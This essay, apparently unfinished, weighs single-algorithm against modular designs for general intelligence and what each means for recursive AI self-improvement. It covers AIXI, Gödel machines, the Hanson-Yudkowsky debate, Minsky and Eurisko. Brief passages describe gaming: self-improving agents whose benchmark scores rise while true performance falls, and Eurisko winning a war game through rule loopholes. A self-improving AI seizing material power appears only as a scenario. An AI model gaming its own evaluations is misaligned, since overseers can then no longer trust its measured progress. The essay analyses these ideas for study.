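# One general learning algorithm or many specialised parts: two routes to self-improving general intelligence

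## What "single-algorithm" and "modular" mean, and what self-improvement requires

Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about what a machine with general intelligence would consist of. The single-algorithm view holds that one general learning procedure, given data and computing power, is enough. The modular view holds that general intelligence needs many specialised algorithms, each developed for its own kind of task and then combined. Researchers also disagree about which design is easier to improve step by step, especially when the system improves itself.

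Whether intelligence depends on one algorithm or many specialised parts affects how fast AI could improve itself, but it isn't obvious which would allow faster improvement. If a single algorithm lies behind every ability, a better version could improve them all at once, and a machine that found one such version might soon find another. If there are many separate parts, an engineer or a machine has to improve each one, which seems slower. But they can take out, rewrite and test a part that does one job while the rest keeps running.

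General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform well across a very wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the learner for. *General intelligence*, an introductory entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, contrasts bees and beavers, which build hives and dams by instinct, with a human who can watch both and invent a giant dam with honeycomb reinforcement. The entry attributes this to a "central cognitive capability", which already leans towards the single-algorithm view. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines general intelligence as the ability to reach many goals in many environments and denies that it is a unified capacity. Defining it by goals and environments is more useful here because this describes what a system can do and leaves open how it does it.

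### Models, agents and scaffolds

Most of the systems in dispute today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the target, and making a small change to each weight to reduce the error. The usual method for choosing these changes is gradient descent. A language model is a neural network trained this way to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

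In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use "agent" only for a model that runs in a loop, not one that answers a single question and stops. The agent takes in the current state, chooses an action such as running a program, looks at the result, and repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. The software that makes this possible is called the scaffold, or harness. It includes the standing instructions to the model, the tools it can call, its stored memory, and the code that decides what happens next. The scaffold is separate from the model's weights, and both people and the agent can read and edit it.

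Transfer is the extent to which getting better at one kind of task also makes a system better at others. For example, learning to program in one language probably helps with learning the next, but memorising chess positions does little to improve play at Go.

### Three levels at which a system can be single or modular

A system may count as one algorithm or many depending on whether we look at the learning procedure, the trained system it produces, or the combination of models, tools and agents used in practice.

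They do differ for Claude Science, a research application built on Anthropic's Claude language models. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) says that scientists deal with a generalist coordinating agent, which has more than 60 skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and structural biology. This agent can start further agents and call on specialist agents that users have created. A reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. The application also has access to separate life-science models, including Evo 2, which works on DNA sequences, and OpenFold3, which predicts the shapes of molecules.

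Claude Science is clearly modular in how its parts are assembled. Its central component is a general language model, which other customers use to write software or draft contracts. The product's design doesn't show whether specialised parts have formed inside that model's weights. Claude and the biology models learned in much the same way, by gradient descent on large bodies of data. The biology models differ from Claude in their training data and network architecture.

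The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes an experiment from August 2026 on binders, small proteins that latch tightly onto a target, as many drugs do. Two Claude models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing open-source models for designing and folding proteins, and screened the candidates, using up to 12,500 hours of processor time over a 48-hour session. Supporters of the single-algorithm view can point to the general model that made the decisions, and supporters of the modular view can point to the folding models it relied on. The experiment does little to settle the debate, because it did not test whether a general model could have learned to do the folding itself.

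Some multi-agent systems are also less modular than they look. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives several examples of products that run multiple instances of a language model on one problem. In Anthropic's Research feature for Claude, a lead agent plans an inquiry and then creates other agents that search in parallel. When the agents in such a team have the same weights, they differ only in their instructions and in what they have read so far. Such teams are good evidence about convenient ways to organise work, but poor evidence that intelligence needs different algorithms for different tasks.

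A general learning procedure may also produce a modular result. Gradient descent changes whichever weights reduce the error, so if handling faces and grammar separately works best, separate circuits for them can form in a network that started with none. Modules that form this way are called learned modules, to distinguish them from innate modules, which exist before learning starts. In the debate over the human brain, strict modularists think the genome builds one algorithm for intuitive physics, another for living things and another for social relations, each perhaps with some learning of its own. Their opponents think the genome builds one large learning algorithm, which then forms a model of the world over a lifetime. That model could be modular or not, and either outcome is consistent with a single general learner.

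So finding specialised parts inside a trained network does not refute the single-algorithm view. Evidence that the parts had to be there before training would count against it, as would an ability that a purpose-built algorithm has but a general learner cannot acquire from any amount of data.

### Compact and ensemble intelligence

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, a LessWrong essay whose author labels it "exploratory and unconfident", describes the disagreement in terms of optimisers. An optimiser is any process that searches for options that score well by some measure. The essay defines general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimisation", a phrase it takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

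According to the compact hypothesis, some algorithms optimise well across real-world domains without being composed of narrower optimisers. These algorithms must be efficient. Random search does not qualify, although it would eventually solve any problem with finitely many possible answers. The algorithms need to handle only problems that occur in the real world or, in weaker versions of the hypothesis, only common or important ones.

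The ensemble hypothesis denies this. It holds that an optimiser with no narrower optimisers inside it is very inefficient, is not universal in the sense that matters, or cannot exist at all. A general optimiser must therefore consist of many narrow ones, plus a procedure that selects or generates the right ones for each problem and combines their results. The two hypotheses differ on how much learning transfers between domains. If general intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one domain reliably helps in others. If it is an ensemble, a system mostly has to learn each new domain separately, and the author concludes that AI would improve considerably more slowly.

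A single short formula defines AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. Oddly, the essay counts AIXI and its approximations as not compact, even though their Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces them) might appear low. It gives no reason, but the likely one is that AIXI predicts by weighing every computable explanation of what it has observed, so the formula sums over infinitely many specialised predictors. A phrase like "one simple algorithm" conflates having a short description with having no parts.

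A larger difficulty is that some learners make their own specialised parts. A commenter under the essay proposed three classes of agent instead of two. A simple agent applies one process to every task. A universally adaptable agent needs special-purpose processes but can generate them as tasks arise. An ensemble-specialised agent has a stock of such processes and little ability to go beyond it. The commenter thought that humans are clearly not simple agents, but that for many purposes the important distinction is between agents that can adapt and agents that cannot. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis had mostly referred to universally adaptable agents, since the world contains too many kinds of problem for any fixed stock of processes.

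That reply makes it harder to map the essay onto the older dispute, because the essay is about the structure of the trained system, while the single-algorithm view is about the procedure that learns. A general procedure that grows specialised parts as it needs them falls under the ensemble hypothesis, but supporters of the single-algorithm view can also claim it as a success, since one learning procedure made all the parts.

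The commenter and the author also disagreed about how far improvements would transfer in an adaptable learner. The commenter expected anything that made the learner better at producing special-purpose processes to help widely. The author answered that the learner would mostly pick up new domains faster, without becoming more accurate across the domains it already knew. This matters for self-improvement because a system that has only become a faster learner must still relearn its existing skills, with more data and computing time, before they improve.

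### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The statistician I. J. Good is a well-known source of the idea of a machine that designs its own successor. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its famous form. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

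Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on whether the machine is one algorithm or many. He expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess what principles its successors would devise. However, the argument does not establish how much better each successor would be. If further gains become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, progress slows and no explosion follows.

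The modern name for the process is recursive self-improvement, and surveys from 2026 define it more exactly. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, set two conditions: the system keeps the changes it makes to itself, and the changed system goes on to make further changes. They treat the system at round *t* as a pair, the model and its harness, and write a round of improvement in a form that simplifies to

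$$A_{t+1} = U(A_t)$$

Here *A* is the system and *U* is the whole update. In each update, the current system helps build a candidate version of itself, the candidate is assessed using feedback such as test results, and a rule determines what to keep. The loop is recursive because the system carries out part of *U*, so a change to the system can alter how it makes the next change.

A system can alter how it makes its next change without getting better at making it. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish the agent from the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and applies changes, and warn that a better agent is not necessarily a better improver. Their example is AIDE², in which an outer program repeatedly rewrote a research agent, improving the agent while the outer program stayed the same. When the improved agent and the original outer program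 were later compared as improvers from the same starting point, they achieved nearly equal results. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense requires a system to change itself, keep the change, and become better at making the next one as a result.

Ordinary optimisation lacks that last step. A training run repeatedly changes a network's weights and keeps the results, but the gradient descent rule stays the same throughout, and the network's growing skill does not improve it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also hold that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. Their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, has the same title as the one by Chen and colleagues but is a different work.

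In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a three-level scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily improving it, as some computer viruses do. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and meets diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement improves the system's ability to improve itself. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all of today's self-improving language models and agents in the weak class, and judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

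A model can spend more computation on a single answer by drafting, criticising and revising a solution, or by producing a hundred solutions and picking the best. This may make the answer much better, but by itself it leaves the model and its scaffold unchanged. Chen and colleagues sort such methods by how long their effects last: a revised answer lasts only for the episode, an adjustment of the weights during use lasts for a session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

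The boundary is easy to cross, though. In a training method named STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the reasoning that led to correct answers is kept for further training. That training changes the weights, so computation that would otherwise have produced only a few good answers has a lasting effect on the system.

Recursive self-improvement can involve a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program rewriting itself. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the improvements from one cycle only have to add to the capacity for the next. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term more strictly, to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this had not yet happened. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to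 Anthropic's codebase, while people still chose most of the goals. If the faster coding speeds up development of the next model, Anthropic may already have a recursive loop under the looser definition.

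## The case for one general learning algorithm

The single-algorithm view is easiest to defend if we assume unlimited computing power. Mathematicians have proved that one short procedure could then learn to predict anything a computer could generate. One more line of mathematics extends the procedure from predicting to acting. No real computer can run either version, but they are the best evidence that general intelligence need not consist of many separate methods.

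### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method of prediction. Suppose ones and zeros arrive one at a time and we have to guess the next. The method starts with every program that could be producing them and gives each a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. It discards any program whose output disagrees with a digit that arrives. The prediction is a weighted vote among the programs that remain.

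This vote can't be wrong very often. The starting weights add up to at most one, and each wrong vote eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The shortest program that produces the sequence, which is $K$ bits long, is never eliminated, so the total never falls below that program's weight of $2^{-K}$. The method therefore makes at most $K$ mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Leike and Hutter (2015) give this bound in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* and note that using a different programming language changes it only by a constant. For sequences that involve chance, Hutter shows in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* that the ratio of the method's losses to those of a predictor that knows the true probabilities approaches one as losses accumulate. The bound is weak for complex sequences, since the method may make a million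 mistakes on a rule that takes a million bits to write down.

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's extension of the method to an agent that acts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The agent runs for $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, such as +1 for winning a game of chess. Each $q$ is a program that might be the agent's environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum on the right, which is Solomonoff's, adds up the weights of all programs that fit the history so far and would go on to produce one particular future. The square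 bracket contains the total reward in that future. The alternating sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima select the best available action at every later step. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

The formula has no terms for vision, language or chess. Hutter argues that logical reasoning and most other traits of intelligence would emerge because they help to collect reward, much as the one-line rule $z \to z^2 + c$ generates an endlessly intricate fractal. He makes this claim only for ideal rational behaviour, and expects any model of human intelligence to be messy.

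Hutter proved that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own actions. He also proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Based on such results, Hutter (2003) called AIXI "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Leike and Hutter later weakened that claim by showing that every policy, including one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal across the class of all computable environments.

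Leike and Hutter also found that AIXI depends heavily on the choice of $U$, which fixes how long each program is and therefore what the agent assumes at the start. A predictor recovers from bad starting assumptions because the data keep correcting it, but an agent may not, because it never sees the results of actions it does not take. They constructed a $U$ that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from some arbitrary routine means zero reward for ever. As long as the routine gives tolerable reward, AIXI sticks to it and never discovers the error. Adding a rule that makes the agent explore can alleviate the problem, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). So even the ideal general agent needs either sensible starting assumptions or an extra component. This weakens the single-algorithm view only slightly, since an exploration rule is itself quite general.

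The amount of computation AIXI needs is a much bigger difficulty. To find the weights, AIXI must know which programs generate the history, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never produce the next output from one that is merely slow. At best, a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, with no sign that it has settled. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (Hutter, 2000) gives a computable version that outperforms any agent limited to time $t$ and program length $l$, but its computing time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$. When $l$ is 300 bits, about forty characters of text, $2^l$ already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. A drastically simplified approximation did learn noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error, without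 being told the rules.

The theorems therefore do not refute the modular view. Its supporters can agree that one procedure suffices with unlimited computation and still hold that intelligence needs specialised algorithms to be feasible on any computer we could build.

### The Gödel machine

AIXI never changes its own formula. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is the corresponding ideal for a system that improves itself.

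1. Designers load a computer with a starting program. Part of the program deals with the outside world, and any ordinary learning algorithm will do. Another part, the proof searcher, looks for mathematical proofs.
2. The program also contains axioms. They describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, whatever the designers know about the environment, the starting program itself, and a utility function, typically the reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.
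3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program together with possible proofs. It is looking for a proof that making a certain rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program alone and searching on.
4. On finding one, the machine carries out the rewrite immediately. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may even replace the utility function, if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

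Schmidhuber proves that, if its axioms are consistent, such a machine will not settle for a small gain when it would do better to keep searching. It rewrites itself only after proving that rewriting now is worth more than searching further, and the value of searching further includes every better rewrite it might find later. The machine's proof also takes into account how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, so its self-improvement can be fully recursive.

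Some of these proofs are easy. If a change doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a moment to install, the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating exact utilities. But a proof can use only the axioms, and the benefit of most changes to a learning system depends on facts about the world that the axioms don't include. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, make this point about systems evaluated with noisy tests, and replace each proof with a statistical certificate that a change has helped. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof from a given set of axioms. The machine will therefore miss some real improvements because no proof exists, and others because the proof is too long to find in its lifetime.

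The difficulty remains even if the agent no longer requires proof. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check that always finishes can approve every improvement and nothing else. The argument starts from an agent that fails a task and a candidate replacement that begins by running the check on itself. The candidate then fails the task if the check approves it and succeeds if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. The Gödel machine is consistent with this theorem because it accepts only changes it can prove are improvements and misses the improvements it can't prove.

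Engineers usually make the opposite compromise and test candidates for a limited time. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, uses benchmark scores in place of the proof Schmidhuber required. A time-limited test can measure the time-limited score with perfect reliability, but Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers true performance.

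The machine in Schmidhuber's theory is free to rewrite everything at once, but he also remarks that the benefit of a limited rewrite is often easier to prove than that of a total one, which is a point in favour of modular design. In his example, an agent has an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should leave now, and can work out the details of the route later.

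### The Bitter Lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error), made a historical case for general methods in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that for seventy years, AI researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then stalled, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook this approach. He cited chess, where deep search beat programs built around human strategy, and Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where learning beat methods based on human knowledge. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are hopelessly complicated, and that researchers should build in only the general methods, search and learning, that let a system find those contents for itself.

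The best-known objection is that the winning systems contained plenty of human design. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that the people who designed image-recognising networks had built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips made for chess and a hand-tuned formula for evaluating positions. Even AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games, started with the rules and a search procedure.

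Sutton's defenders answer that the structure that remains is general, useful for any image and not just for cats, and that less of it is needed as computing power grows. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, lack most of the built-in assumptions Brooks had in mind. They did worse than the older networks when trained on modest image collections but better when trained on very large ones.

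That reply is fair, but it makes the lesson a claim about a trend. Some designed structure may still help at any given computing budget, and the history doesn't show how little of it a system could eventually need. Sutton's argument also doesn't support the idea that a few brilliant insights remain to be found. If old methods keep winning because computers get cheaper, insight deserves less of the credit, and Hanson used much the same observation against Yudkowsky.

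### Yudkowsky's six reasons and Hanson's replies

In 2011, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, debated at the trading firm Jane Street whether one AI project could improve its system so fast that it outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson thought the answer depended on architecture, the general design of a thinking system, and content, the specific knowledge and skills it holds. He thought a small project could win only if a few powerful insights into architecture remained to be found. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes the transcript, in which Yudkowsky guesses that building a mind requires "about ten more insights", definitely not one and not a thousand. So he does not hold the single-algorithm view in its purest form, though he speaks of a "core trick called learning". In his blog post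 *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson lists six reasons that Yudkowsky gave and replies to each.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern statisticians summarise as a common IQ factor. Yudkowsky thought it significant that thirty IQ points, a tiny difference compared with redesigning the brain, make a large difference to what people can do. Hanson answered that the correlation might come from clever people marrying each other, from abilities that reinforce one another, or from some resource in brain chemistry that affects everything. None of these explanations requires high-IQ people to have a piece of brain architecture that others lack. Yudkowsky's own argument in the same debate, that all healthy humans share the same complex machinery, also counts against such a difference. If a mechanism needed ten genes and each were present in half the population,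 only about one person in a thousand would have the complete set. The IQ factor is poor evidence for undiscovered architecture. It is slightly better evidence that one adjustment can raise many abilities together, but if that adjustment is just more of some resource, every competing team can buy it.

Yudkowsky's examples of reasoning failures included the Wason selection task. People see cards with a number on one side and a letter on the other, and must say which to turn over to test the rule that an even number always has a vowel on its back. Most fail to pick the correct cards, the even number and the consonant. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, that such errors may do little harm in real decisions, and that cheaper computing will improve reliability without new ideas. The failures show that better reasoning than ours is possible, but they give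 little evidence about whether a handful of insights would be enough to achieve it. Yudkowsky also noted that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, but a pocket calculator can do this with a narrow, specialised algorithm.

Yudkowsky drew two of his reasons and his best argument from comparing humans with chimpanzees. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he considers too little time to evolve much complex new machinery, and the two brains have almost the same areas. Yet humans dominate the planet, and chimpanzees' knowledge gives them no advantage in any branch of science. Hanson attributes human dominance to culture. In his account, language let people share and accumulate discoveries, but culture yields little until a species has enough of it to cross a threshold. Chimpanzees gained nothing from being second because they could neither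 copy humans nor trade with them.

Hanson is less convincing on why chimpanzees cannot do science. He observes that people with low IQs cannot hold top positions either, despite having the same brain design as everyone else, and that chimpanzees do no useful work for us because they are not domesticated. This explains why nobody employs chimpanzees, but not why Kanzi never came near doing research. Kanzi was a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, who grew up among researchers and learned a surprising amount by watching them teach his mother. When Yudkowsky asked directly whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said that many laboratory jobs don't need much intelligence.

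Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science. The experimental method was one general trick that worked in both chemistry and biology, and the specialised skills followed. Hanson pointed out that brains did not change when science began, and suggested that people had probably tried similar things before in communities too small to sustain them. He is right about the brains, so science is not an architectural insight in his sense. But it is still a good example of one general procedure speeding up learning in many fields, which is much of what the case for a single algorithm requires.

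Yudkowsky's last reason was that teams trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) concentrated on architecture, wrote their own code, and shared little content. Hanson replied that these teams were a small minority, that most AI researchers collected small insights, and that academic journals discouraged large projects to combine them. Hanson's reply is more convincing, because the habits of a small field in 2011 were never strong evidence about what intelligence requires.

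The replies weaken most of the list, but the human case survives. Hanson granted that something important changed between the common ancestor and us. He asked how many more such changes there were, since a project starting in a basement would need architecture good enough to outweigh everything the rest of the world already knew. Yudkowsky thought one or two might be enough. Neither had a way to count insights that nobody has had yet. They also could not always agree on what would count as an insight. Hanson said that if an improved architecture consisted of a million little pieces, he would call it "content". Hanson's positive reasons for expecting few big insights, drawn largely from the economics of innovation, belong to the case for specialised parts.

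### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem in terms of investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks how much further a system improves when it invests its improved intelligence in improving itself again. He borrows $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes.

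If $k$ for intelligence is below one, each gain leads to a smaller one and progress fades. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a system that gets a return of only $\log(w)$ from work $w$. With $w = 1000$ and natural logarithms, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting it gives $\log(1006.908)$, or 6.915, and further reinvestment barely changes the result. If $k$ is slightly above one, AI speeds up growth gradually, as new technology has done in the world economy. If $k$ is far above one, and the system can reinvest within hours and without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an intelligence explosion.

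Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high $k$ is human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements to the brain do not seem to have become drastically harder to find. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if better neural algorithms had met sharply diminishing returns, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Selection also acted on hominids from outside at a roughly steady pressure, whereas the pressure from a machine improving itself would increase as the machine became more capable.

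Yudkowsky takes Hanson's point about culture seriously. Language may have been a threshold that a species can cross only once, in which case the gap between chimpanzees and humans would not recur between humans and machines. He answers that humans may be barely over the threshold, since we cannot copy skills directly from brain to brain as computers could. He admits that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot, and that one-time gains of this sort are hard to confirm or rule out from historical growth records.

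So the evidence for a high $k$ comes largely from one evolutionary line, and it measures reproductive success, which is only loosely related to the ability to design minds. The argument also doesn't require a single algorithm, since natural selection could have produced the same record by tuning hundreds of specialised circuits. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a self-improving AI gains great material power when it solves protein structure prediction. Specialised folding models have since become good at this task without help from a general AI.

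### Hall's universality

None of this settles whether self-improvement has a ceiling. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) approaches that question through an analogy with computers. A computer is universal if it can run any program that any other computer can, and universality takes surprisingly little machinery. Universal computers differ in speed and memory but not in which problems they can solve. Hall asks whether learning has a similar threshold, at which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this hypothetical ability universality too.

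An AI that reached the human level might not have crossed the threshold. If people can build an AI as capable as a person, that AI could presumably build another as capable as itself, but this doesn't mean it could build a better one, let alone an endless series. Chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build a chimp-level AI. Humans may also have a limit, though a higher one, and more speed would not remove it. Hall calculated that ten years of falling hardware costs would let a human-level AI read a book in one second, but such a machine could still be unable to form certain ideas.

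Hall gives two arguments against universality. The first is that self-improving programs up to 2007 all eventually stopped improving. The second is that every learner needs an inductive bias, meaning it has to favour some patterns over others before it sees the data. Strong preferences make learning fast but narrow, and weak ones make it too slow to be useful, so any practical learner should have limited generality. But he also cites Solomonoff induction in favour of universality. Nobody can compute it exactly, but there appears to be no fixed limit on how good approximations can get.

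Hall finds the scientific community the most persuasive example. Individual scientists forget, die and get set in their ways, but the community continues. Because its members have different biases, some of them eventually find one that fits the part of the world they are studying. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that science has it, while the average person may fall just short. He therefore expected self-improvement to take off only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and to be slower than others feared. Science has shown no visible limit over a few centuries, which is encouraging but does not prove that there is none.

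Hall's forecast that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, has already failed, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. A large community of AI researchers may be easier to assemble than he supposed, because one trained model can run as thousands of copies. But copies with the same weights are likely to share the same biases, and Hall's argument depends on the community's members having different biases.

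## The case for many specialised parts

Hall's scientific community succeeds because its members think differently from one another. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, thought that a single mind works in much the same way, except that its parts are far simpler than scientists. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he argued that intelligence comes from many small processes, none of them intelligent. He thought it was a mistake to look for one principle behind them all, as a particle physicist might.

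### Minsky's society of mind

Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert came to this view by building a robot. In the late 1960s they and their students gave a computer a television camera and a mechanical hand so that it could copy structures made of children's building blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that the work took several years and hundreds of little programs, with names like Move, See and Grasp. The robot could rarely work out an object's shape from the camera alone, so it also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. Minsky wrote that "no single method ever worked well by itself".

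Minsky uses "agent" to mean a component simple enough to understand, which is much smaller than today's AI agents. Agents combine into agencies, which do what no single agent can. One kind of agency, the "difference-engine", compares the present situation with a goal and switches on a method for reducing each difference it finds. A "K-line" records which agents were active when the mind solved a problem and switches them on again when a similar problem comes up. Other agents suppress lines of thought that have led to trouble before, and a "B-brain" monitors the rest of the mind for unproductive habits such as repeating the same steps.

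Agents in such a mind have trouble communicating because they represent things in different ways. Minsky thought translation between simple agents would be especially hard, since they share so few concepts. His main solution was to link their representations. When one agency updates its record of where an object is relative to the body, a linked agency updates its record of where the object is in the room, without any message passing between them.

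Minsky also argued that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from finding new ways to manage what one already knows, which he called Papert's principle. This is a good point for the other side, because if a better way of managing existing skills makes hundreds of them more useful, a mind with many parts can still gain a lot from one change.

The block-building robot is weak evidence about intelligence in general. It showed that no single method people could write by hand in the 1960s was enough, but it didn't test whether one learning procedure could have acquired all the methods. No one has tested the whole theory either. Singh found few attempts to implement much of it, partly because Minsky scattered its mechanisms through the book.

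### Eurisko and Cyc

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a program called Eurisko that improved some of its own parts. His earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. AM eventually stopped making progress because it could not discover new heuristics for the new fields it had opened up. Lenat designed Eurisko to treat heuristics as another subject to investigate, so that its rules could examine and modify other rules.

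Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that getting a program to discover new heuristics was much harder than he expected. His earlier program, AM, had worked by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is so close to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always produced rubbish. Lenat solved this by dividing each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for such things as when the rule applied, what it did and how well it had worked. Small changes to these slots usually produced a rule that at least meant something.

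Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game, *Traveller*, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering over a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, compared the winner with the loser, and proposed general principles that would explain the result. It checked these against earlier battles and used those that held up to guide the next designs. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 mostly small, slow and heavily armoured ships, while most human players brought about twenty huge ones. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a different fleet.

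Lenat put the win at 60% his and 40% Eurisko's. About every twelve hours he had read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He also admitted that Eurisko had mostly found loopholes in the game's rules. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

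Eurisko partly supports the modular view. Its rules included very general methods, such as generating possibilities and testing them, but few of these produced anything useful. Lenat found it more efficient to devise a specific heuristic for each new situation. However, when he and two colleagues reworked AM's 243 heuristics for Eurisko, fifty were enough to cover most of them. A system may therefore need many specialised rules partly because nobody has yet found the more general ones.

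Eurisko achieved little as a self-improving system. About 500 hours of work on mathematics produced 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable new heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also let Eurisko edit its own control code, which decides what to work on next, but the edits always caused bugs. He attributed this to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

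Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since the more one knows, the faster one can learn. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in formal logic. It included facts so obvious that no encyclopedia mentions them, such as that people who die stay dead. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Hanson, who respected the project, conceded in *Debating Yudkowsky* that by 2011 Cyc had a lot of content and still did not learn fast. He suggested that Cyc might need more content, or that Lenat had chosen the wrong content or format.

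Cyc grew to more than twenty million statements, but its learning never accelerated. Lenat's company, Cycorp, sold it to businesses and government agencies, and he ran the company until he died in 2023. By then, language models had picked up a great deal of common sense by learning to predict text. Lenat seems to have been right that a general system needs an enormous amount of knowledge, and wrong that people would have to enter so much of it. This complicates both views, because a general learning procedure acquired the knowledge but would have been of little use without it.

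### Hanson's five reasons

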